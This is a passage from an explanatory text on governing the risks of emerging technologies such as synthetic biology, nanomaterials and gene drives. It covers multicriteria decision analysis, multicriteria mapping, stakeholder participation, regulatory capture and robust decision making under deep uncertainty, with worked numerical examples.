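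Recalculating the scores from the published averages shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of components. Cyberplasm scores low largely because the experts believed nobody would sell it within 15 years. Without that component, it rises from last place to nearly tie with plant microbes for second, at about 4.85. The pigeon ranks first because of the two components for lack of benefit. It scores 7.63 for lack of benefit to human health, although its supporters' aim is to restore a species. Without these two components, plant microbes rank above it, at 5.00 to 4.86.

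So equal weighting is not neutral. It gives a missing health benefit the same weight as a health hazard with the same score, which few people would accept if asked directly. The scores for public concern were also the experts' guesses about what the public might feel, since the experts neither reported their own concern nor surveyed anyone else's. A scheme can therefore include a component for social values but contain only expert opinion about them.

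The scheme also does not compare products with existing alternatives. An average of 5.03 does not show whether nitrogen-supplying microbes would be better or worse than the synthetic fertiliser they might replace. Cummings and Kuzma say that policymakers could use the scheme alongside such a comparison. They present it mainly as a screening tool for deciding where to direct research and public discussion, and advise caution about using their data for current decisions.

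### Choosing rules for cyberplasm

Trump, Cummings, Kuzma and Linkov (2018) used data from the same Delphi project in *A decision analytic model to guide early-stage government regulatory action*. They applied MCDA to cyberplasm alone, ranking forms of oversight instead of products. Policymakers have to decide how strictly to regulate and monitor such an invention while its health, economic and political effects are uncertain. The study presents the ranking as a demonstration of how a government might take a first step.

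The same fact can count differently when ranking rules than when ranking products. Cyberplasm looked relatively harmless in the eight-component scheme because it seemed unlikely to reach the market. A regulator choosing rules for it should give little weight to that low likelihood, since the rules will matter only if somebody builds and sells it.

The experts also had trouble imagining what cyberplasm was for. One told the interviewers that its inventors had "a great little device" but no theory of why anyone would need it. The choice of oversight could well depend on its use. A robot that treats disease inside a patient would call for something like a medical trial, while one that swims in a polluted river would raise questions about wildlife and how to retrieve the robot. Experts with different uses in mind could give different scores without disagreeing about any fact.

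### Who are the experts?

Both studies used the same volunteers, so neither is an independent check on the other. The researchers started from a list of 234 names and hoped for about 50 participants. They sorted those who agreed by discipline, employer and attitude to synthetic biology, then approached more people to fill the gaps. Of the 35 who completed the survey, 17 worked at universities, eight in government, five in industry and five for campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations. About a third had expertise in chemistry, molecular biology or bioengineering, and a fifth in ecology, environmental science or toxicology.

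This balance matters because three of the four products would spread through soil or woodland. Cummings and Kuzma suspect that few ecologists were available because research on the safety of synthetic biology receives little funding compared with development. When a question gets little research, few people become experts on it, so a survey of experts will neglect it too.

The experts also selected themselves by choosing whether to join a project that took many hours and sometimes days of travel. People with strong opinions may have been more willing to join. Cummings and Kuzma acknowledge this, and add that the panel included younger scholars, who may be more enthusiastic about the field. They argue that a survey of experts is not meant to be representative.

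That defence is reasonable if the aim is to collect arguments and find gaps in knowledge, since one ecologist can raise a problem that everybody else has missed, but it is weak for an average, which counts that ecologist as only one of 34 people. Publishing separate results for ecologists, engineers and campaigners would help, but Cummings and Kuzma judged their sample too small to divide. The remaining remedy is to invite different people rather than change the calculation.

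### Trade-offs and vetoes

In an additive total, a high score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. Suppose the invented example includes a third product with a health score of 0 and perfect scores on everything else. Its total is 0.60, higher than the old product's 0.58, even though its health effects are the worst that anyone considered plausible. If those effects include deaths, many people would say that no cost saving or amount of popularity could make up for them.

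Participants who think health should dominate could give it more weight, but small differences in health would then dominate too. With a weight of 0.7 on health, the third product would score at most 0.3. But a slightly irritating hand cream would also score below a useless, non-irritating one, because the same weight applies to rashes and deaths.

A veto threshold handles this better. The participants set a minimum score for a criterion and remove any option that falls below it, whatever its other merits. UK government officials do something similar before MCDA begins, rating each option red, amber or green on a set of critical success factors and discarding the red ones. In the invented example, a minimum health score of 0.3 removes the third product, and the participants then compare the other two by their total scores.

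Thresholds also have drawbacks. A minimum of 0.6 would exclude the new product, which scores 0.5, and a minimum of 0.75 would exclude the old one as well, leaving no options. Somebody has to choose the number, and it may exclude one option but keep an almost identical one that scores slightly higher. A threshold is in effect an absolute limit within a comparison, so it again raises the question of whether the limit applies equally to products already in use.

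Analysts can also multiply the scores instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its weight. A score of 0 on any criterion then makes the total 0, and low scores generally reduce the total more than they would with addition. In the invented example, the new product still scores higher than the old one, by about 0.60 to 0.56, while the third product drops to 0. Multiplying the scores makes sense only if 0 stands for something unacceptable. If 0 only marks the worst option on the list, multiplication would eliminate that option even if it were perfectly safe.

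### When the list of options changes the ranking

A ranking can also change when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose a factory is choosing between two solvents. Solvent A causes 10 injuries a year and costs $200,000, while solvent B causes 20 injuries and costs $100,000. The participants weight safety at 0.6 and cost at 0.4. Following the UK government's method, they score the better option on each criterion 100 and the worse one 0. Solvent A wins by 60 to 40.

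Now somebody adds solvent C, which causes 110 injuries and costs $150,000. It finishes last with a score of 20, but it extends the safety scale, which now runs from 10 injuries to 110. Solvent B's safety score rises from 0 to 90 because B is now close to the best on that scale, and its total becomes 94. Solvent A still has 60. B now ranks above A, although nothing about either solvent has changed. A manufacturer of B would therefore have had a good reason to suggest including C.

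Defenders of swing weighting can reply that the participants misused the weights. They gave safety a weight of 0.6 when the swing was 10 injuries. The swing is now 100 injuries, so safety should count ten times as much relative to cost, whose swing is still $100,000. The corrected weights are about 0.94 for safety and 0.06 for cost, and solvent A wins again by roughly 94 to 91. Swing weighting therefore removes the problem, but only if the participants revisit their weights whenever the list of options changes. It is safer to fix the ends of each scale in advance, for instance at 0 and 200 injuries, so that a new option cannot move them.

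Calculation cannot make up for leaving out an option. For example, a comparison of only methyl iodide and methyl bromide would ignore the other ways of controlling soil pests, however carefully analysts weighted it.

### Whose weights?

The most political numbers in the calculation look like technical inputs. Imagine that a workers' representative and a manufacturer accept all the scores in the first example and differ only about the weights:

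| | Health | Cost | Benefit | Public acceptance | New product | Old product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' representative | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Manufacturer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.575 |

The average favours the new product, but readers shown only the bottom row would not know that the workers' representative had rejected it. Participants can also gain from giving extreme weights when the results are averaged. If the manufacturer had exaggerated its weights, the average would have moved further in its favour.

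Supporters of MCDA can answer that a committee that doesn't use it also weighs health against benefit, but nobody can check how. Written weights at least let the workers see how much weight the manufacturer gives their health. This is a good answer as long as the analysts publish each group's weights and show how they affect the result.

It does not deal with pressure on the analysts. Stirling (2006) argues in *Analysis, participation and power* that quantitative analysis and group discussion are both sensitive to how the question is framed, and that institutions that need to justify their decisions can exploit this. An agency that wants a certain result can look for criteria and weights that produce it, then present the result as the outcome of a neutral method. Replacing the numbers with a discussion would not solve this problem, since the agency can also choose the agenda and the participants.

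Munda (2002) gives two reasons why people may be unable to reduce everything to one scale. The first, technical incommensurability, arises when different sciences describe the same system in ways that do not translate into each other, as when a chemist measures nitrogen in a river and an anthropologist studies the villages that fish in it. The second, social incommensurability, arises when people hold different and equally legitimate values. More data might ease the technical difficulty, but it is hard to see what fact could establish that the workers' weights are more correct than the manufacturer's.

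### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling responded by no longer seeking a single total. According to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, he and others first developed multicriteria mapping in 1997 for a collaboration between industry, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. The arithmetic is close to that of ordinary MCDA, but each participant works through it separately and controls the inputs.

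*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes a typical interview, which takes two to three hours. The researchers supply core options that every participant must assess, so that the researchers can compare the results. Participants may add their own options, and seven to nine in total is usually a good number to start with. They define their own criteria, score the options, weight the criteria and look at the resulting ranks. If the ranking seems wrong to them, they can change any earlier step, provided they explain why.

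The danger of letting participants go back is that someone who already favours one option can adjust the numbers until it wins. Coburn and colleagues would not see this as cheating, because they want to represent each person's view faithfully and record the reasons for it, which they consider at least as important as the numbers. But a ranking from this method therefore shows what a participant believes without testing whether the belief is sound.

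The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* explains that participants also give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion. This addresses the complaint that numbers look more certain than the opinions behind them. In the first invented example, an expert might score the new product between 0.3 and 0.6 on health. Its total would then lie between 0.55 and 0.67, while the old product stays at 0.58. Showing this range keeps readers from mistaking 0.63 for a measurement.

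The ratings of the four synthetic-biology products would have benefited from the same treatment. Their average scores, reported to two decimal places, range only from 4.54 to 5.44. On single components, the experts' answers typically varied by about two points around the average (the standard deviations run from 1.4 to 2.2). The differences between products could still be meaningful, because an average over 34 people varies less than a single answer. Cummings and Kuzma published the variation for each component, but they did not test whether the gaps between the overall scores could be due to chance.

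Participants can also veto options. Coburn and colleagues distinguish criteria, which a participant is willing to trade off, from principles, which allow no trade-off and make an option either acceptable or unacceptable. Public health can be both if someone rejects any option below a certain level of safety but is willing to trade safety against cost above it. Since each participant chooses their own principles, one person can exclude an option that another ranks first, and the researchers report both results.

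In an early study, *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) used the method to have participants compare genetically modified oilseed rape with other ways of growing the crop. Official risk assessments had usually examined the modified crop by itself, and Stirling and Mayer thought these assessments left out many possible effects. They claimed only modest insights for policy from their study. Their companion paper, *Finding a Precautionary Approach to Technological Developments*, lists features of a properly precautionary appraisal, including making comparisons, assessing benefits and mapping different views instead of prescribing one solution. Researchers have since applied the method to many other subjects, including geoengineering and nanotechnology regulation in Denmark, as the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* reading list shows.

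Such a map is most useful when it reveals an option that nearly everyone can accept. The workers' representative and the manufacturer might disagree about the new product but both accept a modified version that scores 0.7 on health and 0.7 on benefit. If its other scores were unchanged, its overall score would be 0.66 for the workers' representative and 0.65 for the manufacturer. The workers' representative would prefer it to both original products, and the manufacturer would prefer it to the old one.

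Often no such option exists, and the map then shows a minister exactly who disagrees and about what. The minister still has to approve or refuse the product, and either decision gives more weight to some people's values than to others'.

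## Who should take part, and what has joint governance achieved?

The scores and weights in an assessment come from the people who take part, so someone has to decide whom to invite. Linkov and colleagues want a wide range of people to work together from an early stage. In 1990 the American political scientist Daniel Fiorino distinguished three arguments for involving more people in decisions about risk. Outsiders may know things that regulators do not, people who will bear the consequences have a claim to be heard, and people accept decisions more readily if they helped to make them.

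### Knowledge, fairness and acceptance

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which soon bind caesium. The soil on the hills was acid and peaty, and the grass went on absorbing caesium. The sociologist Brian Wynne learned from interviews with the farmers that they had criticised an experiment in which scientists kept sheep in fenced plots. The farmers said that hill sheep roam freely and would lose condition in a pen. The scientists ignored this and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

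The farmers would have had a claim to be heard even if they had known nothing useful, because they were losing their income. The same goes for the strawberry pickers who would have breathed methyl iodide. This argument is harder to apply when the effects spread widely. A gene drive released in one country may cross a border and affect people not yet born, and it is unclear who could speak for them.

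A more practical argument for participation is that it helps to gain acceptance. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, published a summary of the nanotechnology project *Establishing a Nanotechnology Risk Governance Framework* that lists faster progress towards environmental targets and "societal acceptance" as benefits of the project's approach. Acceptance is worth having, but a sponsor that wants only acceptance may use participation to win support for a decision it has already made, and protests might then stop without the product becoming any safer.

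The three arguments also favour inviting different people. If the aim is knowledge, a few well-informed farmers may be enough. Fairness requires representatives of everyone seriously affected, including people with nothing technical to add. An organiser who mainly wants acceptance will invite whoever could block the decision, such as a supermarket chain or a large campaign group.

Organisers can easily invite people for one of these purposes and claim success in another. IRGC's *Guidelines for the Appropriate Risk Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2010) aims for solutions that give all relevant groups a voice. It draws on a workshop in Geneva with 24 participants, including experts from universities, governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. Such a group can pool knowledge, but it can hardly speak for people who live near a proposed field test of an engineered microbe.

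### IRGC's rule for widening participation

IRGC widens the circle of participants as a problem moves from simple to complex, uncertain and ambiguous, and Renn gives each stage its own kind of discussion. Suppose a workshop sprays a new coating onto furniture:

- If the only problem is ordinary dust, the regulator and the firm's safety staff can choose a mask and a fan. Renn calls this an instrumental discussion, because the participants agree on the goal and need only find the means.
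- If the particles change in waste water in ways that are hard to trace, outside scientists join an epistemic discussion, which tries to establish the facts.
- If nobody knows the long-term effects, workers, neighbours and the firm join a reflective discussion about how much caution is enough. Too little could make the workers ill, and too much could close the workshop.
- If people disagree about whether anyone should be making such coatings at all, the wider public joins a participatory discussion about values.

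The argument from knowledge is the main justification for the early steps. Fairness becomes more important once there is uncertainty, because someone will be harmed if the guess is wrong. When there is ambiguity, people disagree about values, and experts have no special authority over those.

Renn suggests that a screening board of assessors, managers and major stakeholders should decide which kind of problem a risk poses. This is better than leaving the decision to one official, but the board may overlook a group that nobody yet regards as a major stakeholder, so the classification has to stay open to challenge.

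Organisers must also decide how much power the participants will have. Some common forms are:

| Form | Who takes part | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Anyone who responds | Comment on a draft |
| Advisory committee | Experts and representatives, usually the authority's own choice | Recommend a decision |
| Citizens' panel | Lay people, often from a random draw | Question experts and publish a judgement |
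| Negotiated rulemaking | A government agency and organised interest groups | Draft a rule together |
| Industry code | Companies, sometimes with outside advisers | Set rules for themselves |

### Europe's nanotechnology council

The European Union tried to set up a permanent body for joint governance. In 2018 it invited research groups to create a council for nanotechnology risks, and it funded three projects, Gov4Nano, NANORIGO and RiskGONE, which started in 2019. According to CORDIS, Gov4Nano was to "design and establish" the council. In the *NMBP 13 1st Year Newsletter*, named after the funding call, the Gov4Nano team described seven strands of work that all served this aim. RiskGONE's *Risk Governance Council* page stated that a European council "will be established", and a joint poster, *A New Council for the Governance of Nanotechnology-related Risk*, stated that it would be independent.

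The projects published a blueprint in May 2021, consulted on it that summer and planned to open the council by the end of 2022. It never opened. Aitken, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Development of conditions for an Organisational Form for Nano Risk Governance*, explain that the European Union had meanwhile set up other bodies that covered much of the same ground. These included a high-level round table with ten working groups for its new chemicals strategy and a research partnership on chemical risks. The projects decided not to found an organisation that might compete with established ones, and described three options for others to consider:

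- A round table would bring stakeholders together to discuss particular problems. It would be cheap, but nobody would maintain the projects' data and tools.
- A "House" of risk governance would run the round table and also maintain these resources. It would need permanent staff and regular funding.
- Existing institutions could adopt whichever activities they liked. This would require no new body, but the work would remain scattered, which was one of the main problems the council was meant to solve.

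The projects' consultations suggest that the need was real. As Aitken and colleagues summarise them, more than a decade of research had produced no clear consensus on the risks, and studies of the same material often disagreed. Regulators and companies did not always trust the data. Small firms and campaign groups had trouble getting information, and policymakers found it hard to interest citizens. Participants also complained that when a project ended, usually nobody was responsible for maintaining what it had produced, which was largely true of these three projects as well.

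They did leave some useful results. According to CORDIS's *Future-proof approaches for risk governance of nanomaterials*, Gov4Nano set up a network of 28 members to share safety data, and its findings will feed into seven test guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. NANORIGO tested its framework in seven case studies. RiskGONE worked on test methods and, CORDIS reports, created a database. It also tested a way of assessing ethical effects. Malsch, Isigonis and colleagues (2023) collected stakeholders' opinions on this method in *Testing ethical impact assessment for nano risk governance*.

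The most visible joint product is a website that directs users to databases, guidance and risk assessment tools. Isigonis, Bouman and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Nano Risk Governance Portal supporting risk governance of nanomaterials* that the developers considered letting users run the tools on the site itself. They chose a library of links instead, partly because the tools were incompatible or had restrictive licences and partly because short-lived projects could not pay for the necessary staff. A steering committee from the organisations that built the site now manages it. In 2025 the committee was still anticipating a more formal organisation that might take over. Isigonis and colleagues illustrate the site's usefulness with imaginary users and give no figures for real ones.

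Gov4Nano's coordinator, Monique Groenewold, told CORDIS that the projects had proven the effectiveness of the proposed House, because stakeholders had written research roadmaps and policy briefs together. This shows that stakeholders can cooperate while a project pays for the meetings, but not that they would pay for a permanent body or that regulators would act on its advice. *Governance of advanced materials* (2024), by Groenewold and colleagues, still called for a European approach "as soon as possible", now for the wider class of advanced materials.

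The three projects involved 80 organisations, but the gap they identified between researchers, regulators and the public was still there at the end. One could still defend the decision not to open the council as a success for participation, since the projects consulted people, found that circumstances had changed and dropped a body that might have duplicated others. But members of NANORIGO had wanted to empower citizens and non-experts, as Mullins and colleagues explain in *(Re)Conceptualizing decision-making tools in a risk governance framework for emerging technologies*, and the projects' regular sounding board consisted of 13 experts from research, industry, regulation and civil society organisations. The developers expected the website's main users to be innovators, safety staff, regulators and managers.

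### Gene drives in a student competition

Joint governance has worked faster on a smaller scale. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) is an annual contest in which student teams build biological systems. Its safety committee discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. In 2016, about 11 months after researchers published a proof of principle, a University of Minnesota team arrived at the final event with a project to build a gene drive in yeast.

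Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, call this a near miss. The students had not produced a working drive, and they had thought about the dangers and planned a second drive that would reverse the first. But every check had failed to alert the organisers. A certified professional had reviewed the team's safety form and raised no concerns. The reviewers looked mainly for pathogens and invasive species, and yeast is neither. The university's biosafety office had no reporting rule for gene drives and did not know about the project.

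The committee began drafting a policy during the same event, had leading gene drive researchers review it, and published it in February 2017. It could work this quickly because its members already knew the researchers and had taken part in wider discussions of gene drives. Under the policy, a team may not work on a gene drive unless the committee grants an exception. The team must show that the work is safe, follow published laboratory safeguards and release nothing into the environment. It must also discuss its plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator.

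iGEM relies on teams to declare such work, and can disqualify those that do not. Because some teams don't know the rules or don't follow them, reviewers also read the teams' safety forms and project websites. The organisers defined a gene drive by what it does, so that new laboratory methods would not make the definition obsolete. This confused some students. Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 declared gene drives that turned out to be something else, for instance changes to cells that could never pass them on to offspring. The committee then added exclusions to the definition, and no team has declared one since.

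iGEM's experience shows that an organisation can write a rule with experts in months and correct it after seeing how people misread it. It says less about whether the review would catch a dangerous project, because the committee has not had a real gene drive to review since 2016. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work may simply have discouraged teams. This may be a good result for undergraduates, but a national regulator with the same record might be blocking useful research on malaria. iGEM can also exclude anyone who breaks its rules, and its teams want to compete. A government has to deal with people who want nothing from it.

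Millett and Alexanian work for iGEM, so their account is not independent, though they are frank about the organisation's mistakes. They and their co-authors warn against relying on a few experts, who could be wrong and could not review every project if gene drives became common. They recommend including people whom a gene drive might affect. iGEM's policy requires only a conversation with specialists, although iGEM expects all teams in its competition to consider the social effects of their work.

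### Companies that screen DNA orders

iGEM also requires screening of the DNA that teams order for such projects. Laboratories can send a sequence to a company and receive the physical DNA by post, so a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare each order for a gene with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens, have an expert examine suspicious matches, and check who the customer is. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

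The companies knew how orders arrive and what screening costs, and they had a common standard in place before any government required one. Competition seems to have improved the standard. Earlier in 2009, two companies had proposed a cheaper, automatic check, while a rival trade association wanted human experts to review the matches. The consortium's protocol included human review.

However, membership is voluntary, and a company that screens carefully has to pay experts and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. Screening can also fail. In a test approved by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test shows that a buyer could collect pieces from different companies, none of which sees the whole order. It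 does not prove that the companies would have supplied a complete virus, because the fragments were legal to sell and could not cause disease by themselves. Governments can reduce the incentive to skip screening, for example by letting researchers spend public grants only with companies that screen.

### IRGC's twenty years

IRGC was itself an experiment in collaboration, which grew out of informal talks between leaders from business, government and universities at a Swiss forum. According to Morgan and colleagues, it opened in Geneva in 2003 as an independent foundation, with Portugal's science minister as the first chair of its board. Its early support came from Swiss government agencies, the governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea, and companies including the insurer Swiss Re and the power companies EDF and E.ON.

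After almost a decade, the Swiss authorities reviewed the foundation and proposed that a university host it. In 2012 it moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, which then provided most of its money. IRGC kept publishing for a wide international audience, but it was hard to finance because it was an academic institution that worked like a think tank and served the whole world rather than one country. It explored mergers with other Swiss organisations, found no workable way to continue and closed in 2023. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, took over its remaining funds and publications.

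Morgan and colleagues believe that IRGC influenced research and policy, but admit that it is hard to get beyond anecdotes. Many professional guidelines cite its framework, and Chinese researchers have applied it to subjects from food safety to campus bullying. One board member, Liu Yanhua, was also China's vice minister of science and technology. He later used IRGC's approach to study climate risks as chair of a national expert committee. A former OECD director called IRGC "the scout before the caravan", meaning that it gave early guidance to the people who would write the policies.

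These examples show that people read and used IRGC's work, but not that it reduced any risk. Such an effect would be hard to detect, since an adviser's ideas pass through many people before they reach a law. The evidence also comes from insiders. Morgan chaired IRGC's scientific council, Florin ran its secretariat and Renn led the work on its framework. They had good access to the facts and were open about the closure, but they had devoted years to the organisation and would like something similar to replace it.

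Florin was also a lead author of the plan for the nanotechnology council. Both efforts had trouble with funding because many organisations benefit a little from a neutral meeting place, but none benefits enough to pay for it alone. Aitken and colleagues suggest that members contribute according to their means. This is fair in one sense, but if the richest members are large companies, they could become the main funders of a body that has to look neutral.

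### Does participation improve decisions?

The broader evidence comes mostly from environmental decisions. Thomas Beierle reviewed 239 published cases of stakeholder involvement in the United States in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002). In most of the cases with enough information to judge, participants improved on the existing situation or contributed new facts and ideas. More intensive processes, in which a small group worked together for a long time, tended to produce better results. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions if it is done well, but that it can make matters worse otherwise.

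These findings are encouraging but fairly weak. Researchers may prefer to write about interesting successes, and authorities may choose intensive participation for problems that are easier to solve. Hardly anyone has been able to compare the same decision with and without participants. The findings also depend heavily on the condition that participation is "done well", and people may call a process good only after it has led to a good decision.

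Evidence on acceptance is more mixed. In the 1980s and 1990s, EPA negotiated drafts of some rules with companies and campaign groups, hoping to save time and avoid lawsuits. Cary Coglianese found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that these rules took about as long as ordinary ones and that opponents challenged them in court at least as often. Philip Harter, who had helped develop the method, replied that Coglianese had measured the time unfairly and counted lawsuits that did not attack the substance of the agreements, but even on Harter's account, negotiation did not reliably prevent disputes.

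Britain's 2003 *GM Nation?* debate on genetically modified crops shows that, when a dispute concerns values, public debate may give ministers a clearer picture of public opinion without producing acceptance. Hundreds of local meetings took place and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to the crops. Because these participants had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited small groups from the general public. The recruits were less hostile at the start, but many became more worried as they learned more. In 2004 the government decided to consider each crop separately and approved one kind of maize in principle.

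### Capture, tokenism, delay and false consensus

The most serious objection to joint governance is that industry will dominate. Regulatory capture means that an authority comes to serve the companies it should control. Suppose a rule would cost each of five companies €10 million a year and save each of 50 million consumers €2 a year. The rule is worth having, since consumers gain €100 million in total and the companies lose €50 million. But every company has good reason to send lawyers to every meeting, while no consumer will take a day off work to attend for €2. The companies also hold most of the test data. The regulator can therefore start to see the problem as the companies do without anyone taking a bribe. Regular joint meetings may make this worse by giving companies more access.

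Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because regulators need their data and companies can still lobby in private. In the early 1990s Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with industry and the right to go to court if it fails to enforce the law. Companies might then try to win over the group that holds the seat, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for it. The idea is sound, but a small charity still needs money to read thousands of pages of test results. An authority that wants balanced advice may have to pay some participants and publish who funds the rest. Officials who answer to the public should still make the final decision.

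Participation can also give people no real influence over a decision. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed informing and consulting people as tokenism if they had no assurance that their views would change anything. *Risk Governance of Nanomaterials* (Isigonis, Hristozov and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 60 tools for handling nanomaterial risks, using nine criteria that included "influence on final policy". Influence is hard to prove, but an authority can say beforehand which parts of a decision are still open and explain afterwards why it accepted or rejected each main proposal. If nothing is open, it would be more honest to publish the decision without holding meetings.

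Delay is a fair complaint when a danger is urgent or a useful product has to wait. The nanotechnology projects spent four years designing a council, which would be a long time in a fast-moving field. But iGEM wrote its policy in a few months, because it began with a small group of people who already knew one another. An authority can also start with a small group to write a temporary rule, then involve more people in revising it. Temporary rules tend to last, however, and people who join later may find the main choices already settled.

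Finally, a group that has to agree may produce a text too vague for anyone to reject, or its members may keep their doubts to themselves. Anonymous surveys such as the Delphi method reduce the pressure to agree. IRGC used a similar technique at a 2013 workshop on small nuclear reactors, where participants alternated between presentations and detailed workbooks in which they recorded their own opinions of six designs. The organisers could then report the range of views on whether the reactors might help spread nuclear weapons, without negotiating a common statement.

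IRGC published its 2010 report on solar radiation management under the authors' names rather than as an official product. Morgan and colleagues recall that the board was uncomfortable about issuing it officially because the subject was so controversial. IRGC later did the same with a few other controversial topics. This let the authors make a clear argument, but a government could not have learned from the report what IRGC as a whole recommended.

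## How can one decide when no one can give the probabilities?

Even a well-chosen group of participants may be unable to say how likely a new technology is to cause harm. A regulator who asked soil scientists, farmers and campaigners about the engineered microbes that would supply nitrogen to crops might hear everything from "almost certainly harmless" to "a serious threat to the soil". The regulator would have no record of past releases to judge who was right. Scoring and weighting would not help much, because the score for environmental harm could lie almost anywhere on its scale.

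### What deep uncertainty means

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk, where people can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A home fire insurer faces risk because it has records of thousands of fires, while someone who starts a company to sell an entirely new kind of product faces uncertainty.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty more broadly, as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. For the microbes, scientists might not know whether the engineered genes can pass to other soil bacteria, or how often this would happen. Farmers and conservationists might also disagree about whether cheaper fertiliser is worth the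 loss of some wild plants.

Under this definition, disagreement between experts is enough for deep uncertainty. If one scientist is sure the probability is 1% and another is sure it is 40%, the regulator who has to act on their advice has no agreed probability.

Andy Stirling, who developed multicriteria mapping, sorts incomplete knowledge into four states. They depend on whether people have a firm basis for the probabilities and whether they have one for the list of outcomes:

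| | Firm basis for the outcomes | No firm basis for the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for the probabilities** | Risk: airline accidents | Ambiguity: people disagree about which effects of a modified crop count as harm |
| **No firm basis for the probabilities** | Uncertainty: microbes might reduce harvests, but nobody knows how likely this is | Ignorance: nobody has thought of the harm yet |

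Deep uncertainty overlaps with uncertainty when the probabilities are missing, and with ambiguity when people disagree about values. It covers only part of ignorance, because analysts can include rival theories of how soil works but not an effect that nobody has thought of. Stirling gives the example of chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists realised they were damaging the ozone layer.

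Treating all four states as risk can make weak knowledge look strong. In the same 2010 article, Stirling summarised 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many gave a very narrow margin of error or none at all. A minister who read only one study would not have known that the results differed by many orders of magnitude, or that together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

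### Robust decision making, step by step

Conventional decision analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and recommends the option with the highest average. Robust decision making starts with the options instead and looks for the conditions in which each would fail. Its aim is a robust decision, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be the best in none. As Lempert and colleagues describe the method, it has roughly four steps:

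1. The participants list the actions they could take, the uncertain factors they cannot control, the ways they would measure success and the possible relationships between all of these.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures. Each future is one guess about how the world works.
3. The analysts search for futures in which a promising option does badly and work out what those futures have in common.
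4. The participants change the option to deal with the weakness, or add a new one, and repeat the process.

These analysts use the computer model to produce a wide variety of futures rather than an accurate forecast. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one, because the participants can examine a suspicious future later and delete it.

RAND analysts demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century, with experts from RAND playing stakeholders with different views. No fixed policy did well in every future and by every measure of success. A pollution target did better, but it failed in futures where meeting it was very expensive. The analysts then added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target if costs rose too high, which made the policy more robust. It still performed poorly in some futures, which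 they reported as remaining risks.

This demonstration shows how the method can improve a policy on paper, but its stakeholders were the analysts' colleagues and it used a simplified model of the world, so it does not show that real governments would choose better with the method. Planners have since applied robust decision making to practical problems such as the water supply from the Colorado River, and RAND researchers have used it to study when to allow self-driving cars. In most such cases, it will take decades to find out whether the decisions were good.

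### Regret

Analysts need some way to say how badly an option does in a given future. Lempert and colleagues use regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between what an option achieves in a future and what the best option would have achieved in that same future:

regret of option j in future f = best result any option achieves in f − result of j in f

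Suppose the regulator can approve the nitrogen microbes for all farms, release them in stages or ban them. In a staged release, a few farms use the microbes first, and the regulator reviews the results before allowing more. The regulator considers three futures. The microbes are safe in the benign future, work well on some soils but not on others in the mixed one, and damage the soil in the harmful one. In this invented example, the payoffs are net benefits in millions of euros, with the regret in brackets:

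| Option | Benign | Mixed | Harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 100 (0) | 20 (20) | −200 (200) | 200 |
| Staged release | 80 (20) | 40 (0) | −30 (30) | **30** |
| Ban | 0 (100) | 0 (40) | 0 (0) | 100 |

Staged release brings in less than approval in the benign future because most farms have to wait. It does better in the mixed future because the regulator learns which soils suit the microbes, and it limits the damage in the harmful future because the regulator stops the release after the first review. Its largest regret is 30, compared with 100 for the ban and 200 for approval, so a regulator who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose it.

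A regulator who looked only at the worst payoff would choose the ban, because its worst result is 0, while the worst result of staged release is −30. Considering regret makes the regulator less cautious, because regret includes lost benefits as well as damage. If the microbes turn out to be safe, the ban costs society €100 million, although nobody would see the loss.

Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides the regret by the best available result. It reflects the idea that missing out on $100 matters more when the most one could have earned was $200 than when it was $1 million. Relative regret does not work for the microbes, because the best result in the harmful future is 0 and dividing by 0 is undefined.

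### Can anyone avoid probabilities altogether?

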